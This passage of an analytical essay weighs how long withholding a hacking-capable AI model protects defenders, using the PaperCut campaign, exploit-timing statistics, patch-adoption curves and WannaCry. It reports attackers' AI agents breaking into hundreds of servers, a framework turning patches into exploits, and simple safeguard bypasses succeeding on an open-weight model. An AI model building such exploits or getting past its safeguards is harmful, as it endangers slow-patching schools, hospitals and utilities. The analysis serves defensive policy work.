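Ament and colleagues advise maintainers to keep security fixes private until they are ready to ship, and to move them from test versions to the public release faster. Firefox and Chrome now both update weekly, which still leaves attackers more time than the two days GLM 5.3 was allowed. Private fixes can leak, though, and a hint may be enough to find an exploit, as it was for PHP2Shell. In *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, Schneier (2026) quotes an open-source maintainer who used AI agents to find an exploit before the public patch, "just by knowing roughly what it was about".

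### Four days after the PaperCut patch

PaperCut makes software that schools and companies use to manage their printers. In August 2026, two flaws in the software together let an outsider take over the server it ran on. Attackers were exploiting them by 26 August, according to Beazley Security's *Critical RCE Vulnerabilities in PaperCut NG/MF* (2026). PaperCut published emergency patches on 27 August, according to SC Media's *PaperCut MF/NG flaws attacked with hundreds of AI agents*.

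Four days later, a different campaign began with the patch. GreyNoise reconstructed its timetable almost to the minute:

| Date and time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 August | PaperCut publishes the patches |
| 31 August, 14:44 | The attacker downloads the patched and unpatched versions |
| 31 August, 18:39 | First break-in, at an organization in Australia |
| 1 September, 08:30 | Mass attack begins, reaching 11 organizations in 26 seconds |
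| 2 September, 15:45 | Last recorded break-in |
| 14 September | Deadline for US federal agencies to fix the flaws |

The attacker, probably a Russian speaker, used hundreds of AI agents running on a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. The agents broke into at least 440 servers at 395 organizations in 48 countries. Nearly half of the servers belonged to schools, universities and other educational bodies. Only 12 organizations lost control of their whole network, but one of them, an American high school, lost it in seven minutes.

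CISA added the flaws to the KEV catalog on 31 August, the day the attacker started work, and set a fairly ordinary deadline of two weeks. The mass attack began a day later, so an agency could have met the deadline and still have been broken into 12 days earlier. On the latest Qualys curve, more than 80% of vulnerability instances are still open a day after listing.

*Death by a Thousand PaperCuts*, by the security company Blackpoint Cyber, describes the same campaign based on files the attacker had left exposed on a server. According to the paper, AI reduced the human work of research, debugging and keeping track of hundreds of targets, but contributed no new method of attack. GreyNoise had been following malicious activity from the same internet address since early July, which fits this account. The case shows an experienced attacker working much faster rather than a beginner gaining an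 expert's abilities.

The attacker may not have needed the patch. Others had been exploiting the flaws since at least 26 August, and the attacker searched the internet for existing exploits and also compared the two versions. Still, the agents were developing exploits within about 70 minutes of the download, and the comparison was central to that work according to GreyNoise's timetable.

Google has since found an attacker's tool that routinely turns security patches into exploits. *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits* (Riley, 2026) reports that no human took part. *Google Says AI Agents Now Turn Patches Into Working Exploits* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the tool watched popular web applications for security updates, and *AI Framework Autonomously Weaponized Flaws in Real Attacks, Google Says* (Arghire, 2026) reports its use against real targets. An attacker with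 such a tool can try every patch instead of choosing which ones deserve attention, and attack wherever an exploit works.

### A mean of minus seven days

The best-known measure of attackers' speed is Mandiant's mean time to exploit, the average number of days from a patch to the first known attack. It fell from 63 days in 2018 to −1 day in 2024, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) puts it at about −7 days for 2025 and concludes that attackers routinely exploit vulnerabilities before a patch exists.

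The mean can be below zero even when most attacks come after the patch. Suppose attackers exploit nine vulnerabilities five days after their patches and a tenth 115 days before its patch. The mean is (9 × 5 − 115)/10, or −7 days, although nine of the ten were N-days. Zero-days and N-days also call for different defences, since an owner can't install a patch before it is released. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy (2026), in *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?*, therefore argue for reporting the two groups separately.

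The time to exploit also depends only on the first attack. For PaperCut it was −1 day or earlier, a figure that doesn't reflect the 395 organizations that one attacker hit after the patch came out. ToolShell, a chain of flaws in Microsoft's SharePoint server software, was among the three most exploited in Mandiant's 2025 investigations. At least two groups used it before Microsoft shipped patches, and three more started afterwards. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy cite an earlier study by Bilge and Dumitraş, which followed 18 vulnerabilities that attackers had exploited before disclosure. The volume of attacks rose by up to 100,000 times once the vulnerabilities became public. So even when the time to exploit is negative, most of the harm may still come later, from attackers who learned of the flaw once it was public.

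Recorded dates of exploitation are often unreliable. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy, who work at Luxembourg's public computer emergency centre, collected public evidence on 3,758 vulnerabilities that attackers had exploited. For nearly two-thirds of them, the earliest recorded date of exploitation was the day a catalog listed the vulnerability. Only 590 also had a dated patch. After the researchers removed doubtful cases, the patch came before the recorded exploitation for 307 vulnerabilities and after it for 59. These counts seem to contradict Mandiant's result mostly because the catalogs list attacks late. Mandiant can get earlier dates from its own investigations, but outsiders can't check those dates.

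Rapid7's *Threat Landscape Report Infographic* measures the time until a vulnerability's KEV listing, so its figures stay positive. The median fell from 8.5 days to five, and the mean from 61 days to 28.5. Both companies see attackers getting faster, though their figures differ by weeks.

### Fifty-two races between attackers and owners

Qualys examined 52 vulnerabilities from the KEV catalog for which it knew the date of the first attack, and compared that date with the average time organizations took to repair each one. For 88% of them, the average repair came after the first attack.

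Owners could not have patched in time in 29 of those 52 cases, because attackers exploited 26 before disclosure and another three on the same day. In the other 23, owners had at least a day's warning. Owners were too slow in 88% of the 52 cases, or 46. Subtracting the 29 leaves 17 cases in which they had warning but were too slow. They were fast enough in the remaining six, about a quarter of the cases with warning.

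Some of the defenders' defeats had little to do with fast attackers. Attackers first exploited the WebLogic flaw 71 days after disclosure, but organizations took 242 days on average to repair it. For a flaw in UnRAR, a program that unpacks compressed files, the first attack came after 70 days and the average repair took 178. In both cases, organizations had more time before the first attack than Anthropic's 63 days, but they missed most of the benefit.

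The comparison is unfair to owners in one respect, because it measures the first attack on any organization against the average repair time across all of them. An organization that patched on day 10 counts towards a finding that owners were too slow if attackers struck a different organization on day 3. A better test would compare each organization's repair date with the date attackers first tried to break in there, but few organizations know when that was.

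### Only the vulnerabilities that attackers used

A larger limitation of both Mandiant's mean and Qualys' 52 cases is that they include only vulnerabilities that somebody exploited. A patched vulnerability that nobody ever attacks has no time to exploit, so it can't raise the average. Qualys counted 48,172 new vulnerabilities in 2025 and found only 357 (0.74%) that attackers could exploit remotely and had used, with working exploit code to confirm it. Qualys adds that its 52 cases may lean towards the most prominent flaws, because those attract the research needed to date the first attack.

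Past data suggest that attackers will ignore more than 99 patches in 100, so a mean of −7 days doesn't imply that they will exploit an ordinary patch within a week. That estimate is less reliable for future patches. When an exploit took an expert several weeks, attackers concentrated on flaws that promised a large return. At one or two thousand dollars per exploit, they may find many neglected flaws worth trying, including some that Microsoft rates as unlikely targets.

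The 2025 figures also don't show how capable AI models affect the time to exploit. The mean had already fallen below zero in 2024, and Kutscher blames most of the successful break-ins of 2025 on human and systemic failures rather than on AI. Attacks before disclosure were already common in 2023. Of 138 exploited vulnerabilities disclosed that year, 97 were zero-days, according to a Mandiant study that Bonhomme and Dulaunoy cite. In *Look What You Made Us Patch*, Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues (2026) counted 100 exploited zero-days in 2023, 78 in 2024 and 90 in 2025, with no clear upward trend. Google did not announce the first zero-day exploit that it believes an attacker developed with AI until May 2026, in *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses*. The evidence that AI speeds up attacks on patched software comes from 2026, and so far consists mainly of laboratory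 tests and a few campaigns such as PaperCut.

### When publishing a fix does more good than harm

If patches help attackers this much, a programme that produces thousands of them might do harm. A simple calculation shows when. Suppose 1,000 machines share an unknown flaw, and attackers have a 10% chance of finding it. Without a published patch, they would compromise 100 machines on average. Now suppose a published patch raises their chance of having an exploit to 40%. The damage then depends on how many machines are still unpatched when they attack. Both percentages are invented, but the shares of unpatched machines below come from the latest Qualys curve.

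| Attack comes after | Machines still open | Expected break-ins |
|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 681 | 272 |
| 28 days | 350 | 140 |
| 91 days | 206 | 82 |
| No patch published | 1,000 | 100 |

With these numbers, publishing the patch lowers the expected number of break-ins only if attackers need around three months to use it. Individual owners can still protect themselves by installing it at once, but the disclosure puts those who are slow to install it at greater risk, as IAPS feared.

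A release delay helps by slowing attackers down. In Anthropic's tests, the withheld model built eight Windows exploits from patches and the best public model built none. An attacker who has only the public model may need weeks of expert help to get as far, and owners can use those weeks to install the update. In the table, moving the attack from day 7 to day 28 prevents about half of the break-ins. This benefit covers every patch published during the delay, including those for flaws that people found without AI.

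Withholding the stronger model gives attackers fewer exploits to choose from and slows their access to them, but it doesn't make unpatched software safe, because one exploit can work against every unpatched copy of a program. Opus 4.8 built two exploits for Firefox, and an attacker who got past the browser's other barriers could have used either of them on a very large number of people.

Keeping flaws secret until owners patch faster isn't a good alternative either. A model good at analyzing patches is usually also good at finding unknown flaws, so once attackers have one, their 10% chance of finding the flaw without a patch will rise. If it rises to 30%, secrecy would lead to an expected 300 break-ins, more than publishing would even if the attack came after a week. Owners would also have no patch to install.

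All of this holds only while attackers lack an equal model, and a weaker one is enough for some targets. The PaperCut attacker succeeded with a DeepSeek model in August, less than five months after Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview. By October, GLM 5.3 could attack Firefox within days of a release, in line with the four-to-seven-month lag AISI had measured for open-weight models. GLM 5.3 failed against Chrome, which suggests that withholding a stronger model still protected some software at that point.

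## Systems that update themselves and systems that are never patched

The Qualys curve combines laptops that install updates overnight with routers that nobody has touched for years, so the 27% of instances still unpatched after 63 days is an average. Some systems get all the patching benefit of a delay within two weeks, while others get none however long the delay lasts. Attackers can look for the systems that are still unpatched, so it matters which ones those are.

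### Updates that arrive by themselves

Firefox is close to the best case for defenders, which is partly why Xiao and colleagues chose it for their test. The browser downloads fixes in the background, and the user only has to restart it. A delay's value to Firefox users therefore depends almost entirely on whether Mozilla ships the patch before the withheld model is released.

Companies can get fairly close to this with Windows Autopatch, a Microsoft service that installs Windows updates on an organization's computers in stages. The stages matter because a faulty update can do a lot of damage if everyone gets it at once. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disrupted nearly eight million Windows devices, according to TXOne Networks' *OT Patch Management Playbook* (2024).

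According to Xiao and colleagues, Autopatch typically takes seven days to offer a patch to 90% of enrolled devices, and forces a restart on day 11. The 90% appears to be the size of the last group rather than a running total. The 2025 conference slides *Windows Autopatch and Hotpatch* put 1% of devices in the first group after testing, 9% in the next and 90% in the last. In a 2024 version of Microsoft's *Windows update policies*, these groups wait one, six and nine days. Most devices therefore get no patch in the first week, by design. Microsoft aims to keep at least 95% of eligible devices on the latest update.

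A patch that comes out two weeks before a model's release should reach nearly all of these computers in time, so a longer delay adds little. But Microsoft publishes new patches every month, and each batch leaves the computers exposed again for up to 11 days. Mythos Preview could have finished all eight of its Windows exploits before Autopatch offered the patches to ordinary devices. Delaying a model's release prevents attackers from using it this way only until the model is released.

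### Business servers and the organizations that run them

Servers and network equipment rarely update automatically, because someone has to approve the change and find a time to take the system offline. Qualys found median repair times of 116 days for a flaw in the backup software Veeam and 231 days for one in F5's network equipment. For ActiveMQ, which passes messages between business applications, the median was 530 days. A 63-day delay would end before owners had made half of these repairs, so a longer delay could protect many more servers.

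In the Qualys data, attackers had exploited most of the flaws in firewalls and other network-edge devices before anyone disclosed them, so owners needed some protection that didn't depend on a patch.

Patching speed also varies by sector. The Record's *Organizations patch CISA KEV list bugs 3.5 times faster than others*, an account of Edwards' study, reports that technology companies fixed KEV vulnerabilities fastest. Insurers, credit unions and engineering firms had relatively few of them and usually fixed them quickly. Schools, universities and local governments had many and fixed them slowly. This is consistent with the PaperCut campaign, in which nearly half of the hacked servers belonged to educational bodies.

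### Factories, power grids and water treatment

The most widely quoted figure on patching industrial equipment comes from TXOne Networks' *Annual OT/ICS Cybersecurity Report 2024* (2025), which surveyed 150 senior executives in Europe, Asia, North America and the Middle East. SecurityWeek's *Organizations Still Not Patching OT Due to Disruption Concerns* reports that 85% of the organizations did not patch regularly. IAPS, which used the survey in its argument about slow patching, reports the same result as only 15% patching monthly or more often.

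The 15% is a rough figure, since even a random sample of 150 would have a margin of error of about six percentage points. The respondents were executives describing their own organizations, and we can't tell from patching frequency how many machines get the patches. TXOne also sells a product for protecting machines without patching them. A survey by the Russian security company Kaspersky found that about twice the share of industrial organizations patched monthly (31.4%), and another 46.9% patched every few months.

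TXOne Networks polled 200 executives in November 2025 for its next survey, reported in *From Visibility to Action*. Of these, 90% said they patch "frequently or very frequently", but the company doesn't define "frequently", so the figure isn't comparable with the earlier 15%. Only 24% said that more than nine-tenths of their equipment received the updates.

The reasons for slow patching are mostly practical. In the 2024 survey, 48% of executives mentioned a lack of staff or expertise, and 47% were worried about downtime. 41% said they waited to install a patch until the vendor supported it, since a Windows update may break the control software that runs on it.

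A simple calculation shows how much maintenance schedules matter. Suppose operators' maintenance rounds are spread evenly over the calendar, and every round installs all the patches available by then. The share of operators that install a patch before the model's release depends on how many days are left when the patch comes out:

| How the system gets updates | 13 days left | 63 days left | 126 days left |
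|---|---|---|---|
| Windows Autopatch | Nearly all | Nearly all | Nearly all |
| Quarterly maintenance | 14% | 69% | 100% |
| One shutdown a year | 4% | 17% | 35% |
| No more updates | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Doubling the delay from 63 to 126 days doesn't help the Autopatch fleet, but it protects the 31% of operators with quarterly maintenance who would still be unpatched after 63 days. Operators on a quarterly schedule also lose the most when a patch is late. If the patch comes out on day 50 of a 63-day delay, only one in seven of them has a maintenance round before the model's release.

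Some equipment, including ordinary computers, no longer gets updates. EmberOT's *ICS/OT Vulnerability Intelligence Report Highlights Gap Between Severity Scores and Real-World Exploitation* (2026) reports that 7.5% of industrial security advisories concern discontinued products that will never get a fix. TXOne estimates that nearly 46% of the world's Windows devices stopped receiving security updates in October 2025, when Microsoft ended support for Windows 10. The true figure is lower, because Microsoft offered extended updates to owners who enrolled, but industrial sites have a larger share of unsupported machines than offices do.

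### What is still open after a year

On the latest Qualys curve, the unpatched share fell only from 9.7% on day 280 to 9.0% on day 364, when about 47 million instances remained. Qualys attributes this "structural residue" to systems that are too important to interrupt, are too old to update safely, have no clear owner, or can be changed only at certain times. The residue also includes forgotten servers, laptops that rarely connect, and equipment that staff set up without telling the IT department.

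These reasons are plausible, but they are Qualys' interpretation. The company doesn't break down the 47 million by cause, so its data don't show how many are unpatched because their owners chose not to patch them and how many because their owners don't know they exist. An inventory might help with the second group.

Most of the tail could probably be patched. Every KEV entry has a clear remedy, so products that will never get a fix are likely to be a small part of it. The tail also includes everyday software. About 15% of systems with the WinRAR flaw were still unpatched after a year, compared with roughly 4% of those with Follina, a flaw in Windows. Much of the difference may be because regular Windows updates included the Follina fix, whereas somebody has to update WinRAR separately.

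Owners are also still closing some instances. The fall of 0.7 percentage points means they closed about 3.7 million in 84 days. At that rate, they would need about three years to close the rest, and would close only about 6% of it during a 63-day delay. In the 2021–22 cycle, which Qualys observed for longer, owners eventually closed more than a third of the instances that had been open after a year. "Never patched" is therefore too strong for many of these machines, though the distinction matters little for a delay of a few months.

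### Two months' notice before WannaCry

Microsoft published an important patch in March 2017, and hospitals in England had 59 days to install it before the WannaCry attack on 12 May. Anthropic's delay gave defenders almost exactly as much time in 2026. WannaCry was ransomware, a program that locks computers and demands payment to unlock them. It spread from one Windows machine to another by itself and affected more than 200,000 computers in at least 100 countries.

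NHS Digital, which ran national computer systems for England's public health service, had also sent hospitals specific warnings, with alerts on 17 March and 28 April asking organizations to install the patch. But *Investigation* (2017), by the National Audit Office, Britain's public spending watchdog, found that the Department of Health had no formal way to check whether anyone had done so. NHS Digital had inspected the security of 88 of the 236 trusts, the organizations that run hospitals and other services. None had passed, and NHS Digital could not make them fix the problems.

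WannaCry infected 34 trusts and locked staff out of their devices. Another 46 reported disruption, in some cases because they had shut down their own systems as a precaution. The attack also infected 595 family doctors' practices. Hospitals in five areas had to send emergency patients elsewhere. The health service counted 6,912 cancelled appointments and estimated the total at 19,494. At least 139 patients had urgent appointments for suspected cancer cancelled. No organization reported harm to a patient. The damage would have been worse if a security researcher had not found a way that evening to stop the program from locking more machines.

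Most of the infected devices ran Windows 7, which Microsoft still supported, and the March patch would have protected them. Only a minority of the problems involved Windows XP, which Microsoft no longer updated. Some of the XP systems were inside medical equipment such as MRI scanners. Hospitals generally couldn't update these themselves and depended on the manufacturers, whose support was often poor. By 19 May, the health service had found 1,220 infected pieces of diagnostic equipment, about 1% of the total. That count excludes equipment hospitals had disconnected to keep it safe.

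Hospitals had two months to install an available patch, which was enough time, but many still didn't. By the Sunday evening after the attack, 61 days after Microsoft published the fix, 44% of family doctors' practices had applied the necessary patches, and that was after a weekend of emergency work. By comparison, owners have closed about 72% of instances by day 61 on the latest Qualys curve.

WannaCry shows how much harm a minority of vulnerable machines can do. A self-spreading program needs only one way into a network, and a hospital that can't open its patient records has to cancel appointments even if most of its computers still work. The case doesn't show that the two months were useless, because nobody knows how many trusts the same attack would have infected in March, when hardly any had the patch. The 34 infected trusts are also a poor guide to how many had failed to patch, because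 some vulnerable ones may have escaped when the researcher stopped the attack.

### Protecting a machine without a patch

The National Audit Office also found that trusts could have avoided infection, even without patching, by managing their internet-facing firewalls properly. Trusts with XP machines could have isolated them from the rest of the network. A delay can therefore help the owner of a machine that will never get a patch, if the owner uses the time to protect it in another way.

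The usual method is segmentation, dividing a network so that each machine can communicate only with the few others it needs. Another is virtual patching, in which a device on the network detects and blocks traffic that would exploit a particular flaw. For example, if a water pump's controller crashes when it receives an overlong command, a virtual patch would discard such commands before they reached the controller. However, somebody has to know about the flaw to write the rule, so virtual patching doesn't protect against flaws that an attacker finds first with a newly released model. Segmentation can protect against these too, because it limits which machines can send anything to the controller.

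Attackers could use only some of the 47 million unpatched flaws. Qualys points out that a firewall may block the attack, or that the vulnerable part of a program may be switched off. A later change to the network can expose a machine again, though. Qualys sells a tool that tests which flaws are exploitable but does not give the overall share, so there is no good way to adjust the figure.

Owners say they use such protection. When no patch was available, 46% of the organizations in the 2024 TXOne survey used measures such as segmentation, while 51% relied on closer monitoring, which may reveal an attack but doesn't block it. In TXOne Networks' *Annual OT/ICS Cybersecurity Report* (2026), 88% added other protections instead of replacing their old equipment. But many operators who install network security devices hesitate to let them block traffic, because a wrong setting could stop production.

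Reports of actual incidents are less reassuring. A 2025 survey by the SANS Institute, a security training organization, found that half of industrial incidents began with unauthorized access from outside. Fewer than 15% of organizations had advanced controls on remote access, according to *Number of ICS/OT Cyber Incidents Raises Alarms*. Some evidence suggests that isolation works where owners do it properly. SANS Institute's *8 Takeaways from the Dragos 2026 OT Cybersecurity Report* describes intrusions as slower and easier to manage in well-segmented networks. But Dragos sells industrial security, and the networks it calls well segmented probably also had better staff and equipment, which may explain some of the difference.

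Unpatched industrial machines may benefit when other systems are patched. TXOne's 2026 report traces 96% of industrial incidents to compromises of ordinary IT systems. If a company patches its office computers during a delay, it may close an attacker's route to a controller it can't update. Patching statistics for the controllers themselves would miss this benefit.

Delaying a model's release can do little about attacks that don't require a new model. Palo Alto Networks' *How Legacy CVEs Continue to Shape OT Security* reports that 15% of the activity the company observed against industrial networks targeted vulnerabilities 16 to 20 years old. Attackers have had plenty of time to develop exploits for those vulnerabilities, so withholding Mythos Preview could not have stopped these attacks. Isolating the machines would still help.

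None of these surveys measured how many machines owners isolated or replaced within a given period, which we would need to know to value a two-month delay. An owner can add a firewall rule in that time, but isolating a machine can disrupt work. During WannaCry, some hospitals that had disconnected their MRI scanners couldn't send the results to doctors elsewhere in the building. Replacing equipment takes much longer. The British government wrote to trusts in 2014 that they needed plans to move off Windows XP by April 2015. When WannaCry struck two years after that date, about 5% of the health service's computers and equipment still ran XP.

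## How long a delay holds before others catch up

Anthropic kept Mythos-class hacking ability from the public by withholding the model for 63 days and then by filtering it. If the filters on Fable 5 worked, attackers may have had to wait until Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3 around 28 August, about 143 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. In that case, the effective delay was more than twice the release delay.

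### What can end it

An effective delay can end when someone steals a login, a rival releases a less guarded model, or the developer's own safeguards fail. It lasts until the first of these happens.

Suppose a developer releases a filtered model on day 63, attackers learn to get past the filters on day 100, and a rival publishes an equally capable open-weight model on day 143. The effective delay is 100 days. It would have been 143 days if the filters had held or if the developer had withheld the model for half a year, because in either case the rival's release would have ended the delay.

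The release of open weights ends a delay permanently. AISI explains that the developer of a closed model can watch for misuse, improve its filters, ban users or withdraw the model. Once the weights are public, anyone can copy the model, run it in private and train away its refusals.

Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks while selected security partners tested the model, and it added systems to screen requests and monitor the model's work. Critics quoted by Baptista and Chen said such protections become harder to enforce after people download a model. *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that when Anthropic's researchers tried simple ways of getting around the safeguards, they worked between 64% and 100% of the time on GLM-5.3 and never on safeguarded Claude models. This result supports the view that Fable 5's filters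 held but doesn't prove it, because Anthropic was testing its own product against a competitor's and a determined attacker would try more than simple techniques.

Two weeks is also very little time for patching. On the latest Qualys curve, about 57% of instances are still open 14 days after a KEV listing.

### Four to seven months in July

AISI's July study is the most careful measurement of how far open-weight models trail closed ones at hacking. AISI compared two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, with older closed models on two kinds of test.

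The first test was a set of 70 narrow tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking weak encryption. A technical person with little security experience could do 18 of them, while eight normally require ten years in the field. Each model had five attempts per task. GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, which came out four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

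The second test was a simulated company network called The Last Ones, with about 20 machines and a 32-step attack path. AISI estimates that a human expert would need around 20 hours to complete it. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older, while DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than a closed model that was not at the frontier even seven months earlier. AISI gives this comparison less weight because it had only a few such networks and a model can stall for reasons unrelated to hacking skill, such as losing track of a long plan.

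Together, the tests gave a lag of four to seven months, down from the six to ten months AISI had measured for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. The true lag may have been slightly shorter, since AISI made no special effort to improve the open models' performance. A full run on the simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5, compared with $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, so an attacker could afford many more attempts with the open models.

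AISI warned against assuming that open-weight models would stay four to seven months behind. In April 2026, Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability it had ever recorded, and no open-weight model had yet had to match a jump of that size. If the lag did hold, open-weight models would catch up between August and November 2026.

### Whether open models have reached Mythos Preview's level

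The first candidate, Kimi K3, fell well short. Moonshot AI, another Chinese developer, launched it on 16 July. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested it and published the results in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). On The Last Ones, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. On ExploitBench, a set of 41 flaws in the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript, it never gained full control of the program, while the best models did so for 20 of the 41.

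Kimi K3 completed the whole network attack in one of its ten attempts. An attacker with the same odds would have about a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent tries (1 − 0.9^10), if nobody noticed the failures. The simulation had no active defenders who could notice them. A model that is well behind the frontier on average can therefore still be good enough for a patient criminal with poorly defended targets.

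GLM-5.3 followed within a month. Z.ai had trained it specifically to find vulnerabilities. *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026) reports Z.ai's figures for the model, which scored 54.4% on ExploitBench, more than double GLM-5.2's score. It also scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known vulnerabilities, just ahead of Mythos 5 at 83.8%.

Outside testers rated GLM-5.3 somewhat lower. The security research firm Irregular ran it through 13 multi-stage attacks, and it completed three at least once, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). That was Irregular's best result for an openly available model, but the leading models did better. On Epoch AI's index of hacking ability, GLM-5.3 scored 160 in October. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, list GPT-5.4 from March at 157, GPT-5.5 at 162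 and Mythos Preview at 165. Some of these scores rest on only a few tests.

Epoch described this as a lag of six to seven months, which sounds longer than AISI's estimate. Much of the difference arises because Epoch counted back from October, when GLM-5.3 was already two months old. AISI counts from one release to the next, which gives a lag of about five months between GPT-5.4 and GLM-5.3. AISI's method is better suited to release delays because it measures the time from when a capability first appears to when attackers can download a model that matches it.

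On the same index, GPT-5.5 scored within three points of Mythos Preview in the same month that Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. From then on, the effective delay depended almost as much on OpenAI's safeguards as on Anthropic's restraint.

Anthropic has conceded that others caught up. Fasano and colleagues wrote on 29 September that models with abilities like Mythos Preview's "have now arrived", because GLM-5.3 could build complete exploits without human help. Epoch's successful attacks on Firefox with GLM-5.3 support this, which matters because Anthropic has an interest in presenting a rival's open model as dangerous. Epoch's failures against Chrome suggest that GLM-5.3 is close to Mythos Preview but not equal to it, which fits the title of Abdullahi (2026), *Anthropic Finds GLM-5.3 Nears Mythos Preview in Exploit Tests*.

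Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, removed most of the remaining doubt. In December, AISI followed up the July study with *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), which tested both models on three new simulated networks with stronger defences than the old ones. Kimi K3.1 Pro did about as well as Mythos 5, and neither completed the hardest network. Mythos 5 dates from June and Moonshot published the Kimi weights in November, so the lag was about five months. AISI concluded that the lag had "broadly held" since July.

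Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that Moonshot tried to make the model less dangerous by removing hacking data before releasing the weights. If AISI tested the same version that the public can download, the released model's hacking skills still matched those of a model that Anthropic gives only to vetted organizations.

An open-weight model came close to Mythos Preview at writing exploits by the end of August, and another had probably matched it at attacking whole networks by November. Those dates are roughly five to seven months after Anthropic's announcement.

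### Checking the forecasts

Amodei estimated on 5 May that defenders had six to 12 months. The weights of GLM-5.3 came out less than four months later. Moonshot announced on its Kimi website that it would release the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro by 4 November, almost exactly six months after Amodei's speech. His estimate was therefore too long for exploit writing, but its low end was right for attacks on whole networks. A company that had planned to finish patching in spring 2027 would have been months late on either measure.

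AISI's estimate of a four-to-seven-month lag was more accurate. AISI had declined to predict when open models would match the April jump, but they did so after five months, which is within that range. Uren, who had called the fight to keep such models from criminals unwinnable, was right that the restriction could not last, but five months is long enough to install many patches.

The lag could still shrink. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), which measures general ability rather than hacking, put Kimi K3.1 Pro only 93 days behind the closed frontier on 3 December. But Amazon's Ergo, another open-weight model, was 177 days behind. The measured lag depends heavily on which developer has just released a model, and one strong release could bring the hacking lag below four months without warning.

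Some commentators had expected a disaster once attackers had such a model. Lambert wrote in early autumn that GLM-5.3 had crossed the Mythos threshold with little visible effect for over a month, and that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos had leaked in April. After the Black October disclosures, he still largely held this view but said he was nervous about it.

The quiet September is weak evidence for his claim about April. By the time attackers could download GLM-5.3, large vendors had spent almost five months fixing flaws with Mythos Preview's help. Attackers with an open copy in April would have faced software without those fixes. Even so, we can't tell how much of the quiet was due to that head start. New tools also take time to spread among criminals, so one month was too short a test.

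### From two months to six

If others catch up in four to seven months, we can use the Qualys curve to estimate how much patching owners can finish before then. By linear interpolation between the measured points, about 18% of KEV instances are still open four months after listing and 13% after seven. At two months, 27% are still open.

How much a longer release delay helps depends on the safeguards. The table shows the share of instances still open when attackers first get the ability, assuming every patch comes out on the first day of the delay.

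| | Rival catches up after 4 months | Rival catches up after 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| Release after 2 months, safeguards fail at once | 27% | 27% |
| Release after 6 months, safeguards fail at once | 18% | 13% |
| Release after 2 or 6 months, safeguards hold | 18% | 13% |

If the safeguards fail, extending the delay from two months to six halves the open share, provided no rival catches up first. If a rival catches up after four months, the last two months of withholding achieve nothing. If the safeguards hold, the extension adds no patching time, since the rival determines when attackers get the ability. The extra four months would then mainly keep the model from defenders outside the vetted group. Z.ai stressed this drawback when it argued that small security teams and open-source developers should have such tools too.

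A developer usually can't know in advance whether its safeguards will hold. The extra months may also be what it needs to build them.

The table's percentages are optimistic because they assume that a patch is ready immediately and that CISA has publicly flagged the vulnerability. The next table relaxes each assumption. For vulnerabilities without that flag (a KEV listing), it slows patching by the factors of 2.6 and 3.5 that Edwards' comparison implies.

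| Effective delay | KEV-listed, patch on day 0 | No KEV listing, patch on day 0 | KEV-listed, patch on day 56 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 63 days | 27% | 41–51% | 68% |
| 4 months | 18% | 31–33% | 26% |
| 6 months | 13% | 25–29% | 18% |
| 7 months | 13% | 23–27% | 15% |

Without an alarm, a quarter or more of the instances may still be open after six months. Extending the delay from 63 days to six months helps far more when the patch comes late. It lowers the share of instances still open by 50 percentage points if the patch is published on day 56, compared with 14 points if the patch is ready on the first day.

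Even a four-month delay can be too short when someone finds a flaw midway through it. If a partner reports a flaw on day 50 and the maintainers need 71 days to fix it, as PHP's did, the patch comes out on day 121. If a rival catches up after four months, owners have about a day to install the patch, and 83% of instances are still vulnerable when attackers get the ability. If the rival needs seven months, the figure is 21%. Maintainers had patched only 14% of the severe flaws in Anthropic's open-source reports by late May, so much of the benefit of a longer effective delay probably comes from giving them time to finish.

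Patches published after the rival's release get no head start against that level of ability. When Mozilla fixed Firefox flaws in September and October, anyone could already download GLM-5.3 and use it to start work on the published changes. Defenders keep an advantage in finding flaws as long as the closed models stay ahead. In October, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra both scored 171 on Epoch's index, 11 points above GLM-5.3. Flaws that only these newer models can find have their own effective delay, which will again give owners four to seven months if the lag holds.

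## Whether organizations can be made to patch faster

If every owner patched twice as fast, a 63-day delay would protect as many machines as a 126-day delay does now. On the latest Qualys curve, the share of instances still open would fall from 27% to 18%. A developer can't extend the effective delay once a rival has released an equal model, but owners can get more patching done before then. Governments have tried to speed up patching with warnings and deadlines, and software companies have tried faster releases and automation.

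### Deadlines for federal agencies

CISA's 2021 directive is the closest thing to a test of whether deadlines make organizations patch faster. CISA's Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalog is public, but its deadlines bind only US federal civilian agencies. In 2023, Edwards found that these agencies fixed 63% more of the catalog's vulnerabilities on time than other organizations did.

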